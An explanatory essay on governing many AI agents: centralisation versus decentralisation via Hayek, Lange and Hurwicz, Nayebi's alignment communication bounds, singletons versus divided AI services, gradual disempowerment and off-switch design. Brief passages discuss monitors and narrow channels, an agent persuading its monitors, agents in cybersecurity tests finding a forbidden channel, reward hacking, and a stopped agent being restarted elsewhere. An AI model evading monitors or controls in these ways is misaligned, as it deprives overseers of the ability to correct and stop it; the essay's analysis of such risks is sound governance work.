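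Two other commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that "gradual" covers several claims, including that AI will improve slowly and that models too weak to be dangerous could still help with alignment research. Some of these could be true and others false. The other commenter shared Yudkowsky's reaction and didn't think that reaction depended on whether progress was gradual.

Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about difficulty and the group's claim is about interaction, so both could be right. The boundary between developers and their AI could be by far the hardest and still depend on the others. For example, how long a laboratory can spend on safety depends on what its rivals and government do. But if one system could overpower everyone soon after its developers built it, a failure at that boundary would leave nobody to deal with the rest, so it would make sense to work on that boundary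 first.

Another reply in the comments relies less on the speed of progress. On this view, nobody has a clear account of what it means to align an AI system, partly because the people and institutions it serves have internal conflicts. Studying the other boundaries could therefore change what counts as success at the first one. Yudkowsky's side has a good answer on survival. Almost every part of almost every principal wants to stay alive, so developers can aim for that without a theory of divided principals. But they need such a theory to decide what the assistant should do when the sales department and the lawyers disagree.

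## What to decide centrally and what to leave to the agents

If a firm's sales department and its lawyers disagree about a launch, the chief executive can settle it. But she can't settle every disagreement among thousands of agents, and agents that belong to different firms have no common boss. Somebody has to choose which decisions go to a centre, such as a head office, a regulator or a single AI system, and which stay with the agents. The table gives the main arguments on four points.

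| | For a centre | For leaving it to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | It can see how decisions affect one another | Each agent knows its own circumstances and can act on them at once |
| **Incentives** | It can take account of harm to outsiders | Agents that keep what they earn have a reason to make an effort |
| **Robustness** | It can stop a failure from spreading | One mistake doesn't reach everybody |
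| **Legitimacy** | People know whom to hold responsible | People run their own affairs and can refuse a bad deal |

### Hayek, Lange and prices

In the first half of the twentieth century, economists argued about whether a government could get the information it needed to plan a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the dispute to Ludwig von Mises. He argued that if the state owned every factory and machine, they would have no market prices, so planners couldn't work out where each would do the most good.

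Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a central planning board could set prices itself. Under his "market socialism", as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains, the government would own the major industries, and factory managers would take the board's prices as given and choose how much to make. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

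Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could have the necessary facts. Much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which lorry will make its next journey half empty. This knowledge is out of date by the time it reaches the planner, and people often can't put it into words. Prices let others benefit from it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

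Lange's plan also left many decisions to people on the spot, since the board set prices but not each factory's methods. The two sides still disagreed about whether a board could adjust so many prices quickly enough, and about why managers would follow its instructions if they gained nothing by it. In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. A fast computer answers the objection that the sums are too hard, but not Hayek's objection that nobody can collect the facts that go into the equations.

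### Counting the messages

Starting in 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz made the dispute more precise. He treated markets, planning boards and votes as mechanisms, in which people send messages and a rule turns them into a result. We can then ask how much communication each mechanism requires and whether people gain by lying.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share 12 hours of computing time. The first hour is worth £12 to Ann, £10 to Ben and £8 to Cara, and each further hour is worth £1 less than the one before, down to zero. Under full reporting, each person tells the centre what each of the 12 hours would be worth to them, and the centre tells each person how many hours they get. That takes 39 numbers, 36 for the reports and 3 for the allocations.

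When the centre uses prices, it announces a price per hour, and each person replies with the number of hours worth at least that much to them. The centre raises the price if they ask for too many hours in total and lowers it if they ask for too few.

| Price | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| £8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| £6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| £7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

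The requests match the supply in the fourth round, after 16 numbers. The last hour each person receives is worth £7 to them and the next would be worth only £6, so moving an hour from one person to another can't raise the total value. The gap is much wider in larger problems. With 100 people and 1,000 hours, full reporting takes 100,100 numbers, while prices take at most 1,010 (ten rounds of 101 numbers) if there are up to 1,000 possible prices and the centre halves the range each time.

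Hurwicz studied the smallest set of numbers that lets everyone confirm that a proposed result is right, as did Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974. For the computing time, a price and two people's hours are enough, because the third person's hours follow from the total. In general, a price system needs n(L − 1) numbers for *n* people trading *L* goods. If we count money as a good, that is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 here. They proved that no mechanism can always reach a Pareto-optimal result with fewer. The proof excludes tricks like packing the digits of two numbers into one, and it assumes that people can divide goods finely, that extra units are worth less and less, and that nobody's purchases affect anyone else.

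Without those assumptions, prices can fail completely. Suppose each of the three instead has a job that needs 8 hours and is worth £40 if finished and nothing otherwise. Below £5 an hour all three ask for 8 hours, and above £5 nobody asks for any. At exactly £5 each is equally happy with 0 or 8 hours, so their requests can't add up to 12. If each person told the centre the size and value of their job, which takes only six numbers in total, the centre could run one of the jobs.

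Full reporting also becomes impractical when people care about combinations of items, because *k* items have 2ᵏ − 1 possible combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that, in the worst case, any mechanism that finds the best allocation has to send about one number per combination, so markets and planners both have to approximate. Some mechanisms need no messages, such as rewards that don't depend on what other agents do, but their guarantees can be very weak.

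Prices don't guarantee honesty either. If Ann acts as though every hour were worth £3 less to her, the requests balance at a price of £6 and she gets four hours. Her gain after paying rises from £15 to £18, but the total value of everyone's hours falls from £106 to £103. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when a small group trades, no mechanism can always be Pareto-optimal, leave nobody worse off than if they hadn't traded, and make honesty everyone's best strategy. VCG payments would keep Ann honest, but to calculate them the centre would need to know more than the final price and amounts. The problem shrinks in a large market, as it does with buyers and sellers who hide their values.

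The number of messages needed also depends on what the centre already knows. If it knew that each extra hour was worth £1 less than the one before, it could find the best allocation from the three first-hour values. A centre that can predict people well needs few messages from them, so AI might change which decisions are best made centrally by improving those predictions.

### The argument that AI favours centralisation

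Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes two obstacles to central control. It turns local knowledge into data that people can send elsewhere, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of that data.

Their model has a headquarters and two café managers. A manager who owns her café has more reason to put effort into it, because she can still run it if talks with headquarters fail. Let α be what her effort would add if she ran the café alone, as a fraction of what it would add with headquarters' help. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of her effort by λ.

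The three divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager adds when only headquarters has joined, and 1/2 to what she adds alone. Central ownership raises the first part from 1/6 to λ/6, while local ownership adds α/2. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

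Now suppose only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, and she can't pass this knowledge on. Headquarters can't make good use of her café without her, so the model implies she should own it, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can learn the same things from sales records, the earlier condition applies again.

Processing power matters too. If headquarters can handle only *K* of *N* cafés, the condition becomes

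λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed 6.0 if headquarters can handle only 20 of them, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Some firms have already centralized decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But much of this happened before modern AI, and concentration can rise for other reasons, such as mergers. The sales figures also don't show where decisions are made within firms, only how large the firms are.

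Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept several limits. People may still handle rare situations better. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. Contracts between AI systems can't cover everything that might happen, especially when the systems create new possibilities. This last point weakens the comparison with older planning debates, because AI gives the centre more computing power but also makes the economy more complicated to plan.

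### The case that AI spreads decisions out

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local operators. A café chain's headquarters has hard-won skills, such as marketing and managing supplies, while many decisions in its cafés already follow a manual. If AI gives those skills to anyone, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

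Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. For example, a chain gains a lot by coordinating deliveries and much less by coordinating recipes. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often decisions are that interdependent.

Who controls the AI also matters. Goldfarb points to Shopify, whose payment and logistics tools let small sellers make their own business decisions. The sellers choose what to sell, but they rely on a platform that can change its terms. One technology can therefore spread out some decisions and concentrate others. Goldfarb also warns that giving everyone powerful tools means giving them to people who want to launch cyberattacks or spread false information.

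Knowledge of what people want may be especially hard to pass to a central decision-maker. The agents in Anthropic's book exchange, for example, predicted employees' tastes only slightly better than chance. Better models and longer records should improve such predictions, but people also form preferences in the course of choosing, and a central decision-maker can't collect those beforehand.

### Agreement on many objectives

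*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how much a group of *N* people and AI systems must communicate to agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to each of *D* possible states of the world. The participants start with different information and beliefs, exchange honest messages, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They count as agreeing when, for every objective, any two participants' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

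Nayebi states that in the worst case this takes at least about

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever procedure they use, and gives a procedure that needs at most about

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. (Both formulas leave out constant factors.) If the lower bound is right, twice as many objectives need twice as much communication, and twice as many participants need four times as much.

The lower bound is tiny for moderate numbers of participants and objectives. For ten participants who want to agree on ten objectives to within 0.01, it is about 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows only if the number of objectives or participants is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

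The N² also looks too high. In the proof in an earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), each participant has a private number and all of them must agree on a multiple of the total. The proof adds up what each pair has to communicate, and 100 participants form 4,950 pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. If everyone sends their number to a hub and the hub sends back the total, 200 messages are enough. The communication needed in this example therefore grows roughly in proportion to *N*, and a valid proof of the N² bound would need a different example or a rule against hubs.

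The number of states is a more serious obstacle. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. Nayebi gives a lower bound that grows with *D*. It applies to procedures in which the participants first bring their different beliefs together in a particular way and each message can shift beliefs only by a limited amount. Other procedures might do better, particularly if they can use structure in the states.

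Nayebi also calculates that two participants with limited computing power could need more steps to agree on one objective than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so real systems may need far fewer.

Someone who learns by sampling has to look at about a million cases to find a problem that occurs once in a million. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The argument shows that overseers will miss rare failures, but not whether training leads a system to them. Either way, it makes sense to concentrate tests on the most dangerous situations, as Nayebi recommends, and to agree on a short list of objectives before a longer one.

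Many arrangements don't need such broad agreement. Ann, Ben and Cara shared the computing time without agreeing on what an hour was worth to any of them, or even knowing. They only had to accept the procedure. And if each AI system has to agree with the people it serves but not with every other system, there are far fewer pairs to bring into agreement. But the model leaves out lying, so agreement could be harder where participants can gain by lying.

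### One system or many

Some people hope that a single well-aligned AI system will settle the remaining problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one top decision-making authority, either an AI system or a world government, for example. The best argument for a singleton is that an authority with no rivals could enforce agreements that nobody else can, and could stop the race between developers that gives them a reason to cut back on safety.

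Having many developers also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But this argument depends on the other developers being unable to contain the disaster. If they can, 100 systems may be safer than one, because a mistake in a singleton's objective affects everyone and leaves nobody with the power to correct it.

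A singleton would still have to weigh one person's interests against another's. It would also need local information, and might well use prices and specialist agents to get it. So having a single system would determine who has the final say, but that system would still need most of the mechanisms that separate agents use.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that instead of one all-purpose agent, developers can build many AI services that each do a limited task, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. Krier, who works on AI governance, develops this idea in an essay for the Cosmos Institute. Just as a company doesn't rely only on its employees' good character, designers can divide a job among several models and restrict and record what they send one another. A checking program could then reject any answer an agent obtained in a forbidden way, such as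 by breaking into the website that holds it. Designers can also remove a permission much faster than they can retrain a model.

One objection is that a clever enough agent will persuade its monitors to side with it. Krier answers that persuasion needs a communication channel, which designers can make very narrow. This works well for an agent that only has to answer yes or no, but less well for one that writes long reports, since whoever uses a report has to read it.

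Limits on communication help only if they cover the channels that agents find. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, for example, agents found a forbidden channel. Krier accepts that designers can get the rules wrong and that individual models still need to be well aligned.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) go further in a paper that compares society to a "polychrome quilt" of differently coloured patches. They reject the assumption that people would all share the same values if they reasoned well enough. If disagreement is permanent, searching for one correct objective will fail, and the practical aim is to let people with different values live together. They propose that communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, that those norms stay open to revision, and that authority be divided among many overlapping bodies.

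Letting each community decide for itself suits questions such as how formal an assistant should be. It is harder to apply when one community's choices harm another's members, or when a community treats some of its own members badly. Someone then has to set minimum standards for every community, and people who disagree about values will probably disagree about those standards too.

### Losing influence without a takeover

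Many systems can keep one another in check and still leave people with little control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Suppose a firm can cut its costs by letting agents approve loans without human review. Its managers might prefer to keep the reviewers, but customers will move to a cheaper rival that has dismissed its reviewers. Each firm's decision is reasonable given what the others do, and each agent may serve its principal faithfully. The changes can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to them, and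 they can then influence the rules that might have protected people's role.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe some of the same risks. Concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, and companies whose AI systems summarise the news can influence public debate. People may also invest less in education if it no longer raises their pay, which could weaken their ability to take part in politics.

The main counterargument is that people can keep legal rights and property after they stop being economically necessary. Pensioners, for example, keep considerable political influence without working. Voters could tax AI companies and require human review of important decisions, and AI advisers could help them see what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these safeguards depend on institutions that are also changing, so people may have to act while they still have plenty of influence. Their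 argument is about a possible future, and nobody has yet measured how far human influence has fallen, if it has. But the argument shows why competition between well-behaved agents is not enough to protect people. Rules that keep people involved have to apply to all competitors, or the firms that follow them will lose business.

### What agents still need in common

Even decentralised schemes have some shared functions. Companies in a market set their own goals, but they use the same courts, and a court can't enforce a contract unless it knows who signed it. Four of these functions matter most for AI agents.

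| Function | What it involves | Who could hold it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting the objective** | Choosing common goals, acceptable risks and whose interests count | Elected bodies, with lasting ways for affected people to object | Whoever frames the questions decides the answers |
| **Identity** | Linking each agent to a person or organisation that answers for it | Several registrars that follow one standard | Surveillance, or exclusion of people without papers |
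| **Enforcement** | Investigating breaches and imposing penalties | Local arbiters first, then independent courts | Bribery or capture by powerful firms |
| **The power to stop** | Pausing agents that are causing serious harm | Several independent bodies | Misuse, or failure to act in time |

Different organisations can set the goals, register the agents, judge disputes and control the off switch, and there are good reasons to separate these powers. A company that held all four could silence any complaint against itself.

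Törnberg draws on Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rule. Constitutional rules settle who has authority, collective-choice rules settle how a group makes its rules, and operational rules govern everyday activity. Agents can have wide freedom in everyday activity while people keep control of the constitutional rules. In the shared job queue, for example, agents could decide when to submit their jobs, their owners could vote on the limits, and the law could determine who counts as an owner. Törnberg adds that the people who set purposes and limits must answer to those affected, a condition that control by a single company's managers would not meet.

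The hardest question is who may set the objective. LaCroix suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. Elections give governments some authority to answer these questions within a country, but an AI system may affect people in countries whose governments have no say over it. Countries can agree by treaty on a few common limits, such as bans on particular weapons. A worldwide objective for everything agents do would need far more agreement, and keeping the common part small reduces how much has to be imposed on people who disagree.

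Giving too many people an off switch will cause needless stops, but with too few, an emergency may be missed. Suppose three bodies make mistakes independently, and each misses one real emergency in ten and raises a false alarm in one quiet month out of 100.

| Who can stop the agents | Real emergencies missed | Quiet months with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 3% |
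| Any two of the three together | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. If the bodies use the same monitoring software, their mistakes won't be independent and the advantage shrinks. Waiting for a second decision also takes time, so one body could be allowed to order a short pause that ends unless another confirms it.

A stop order is also useless if the owner can restart the agent elsewhere. The bodies that issue these orders therefore need the cooperation of the data centres that run the agents, including those in other countries.
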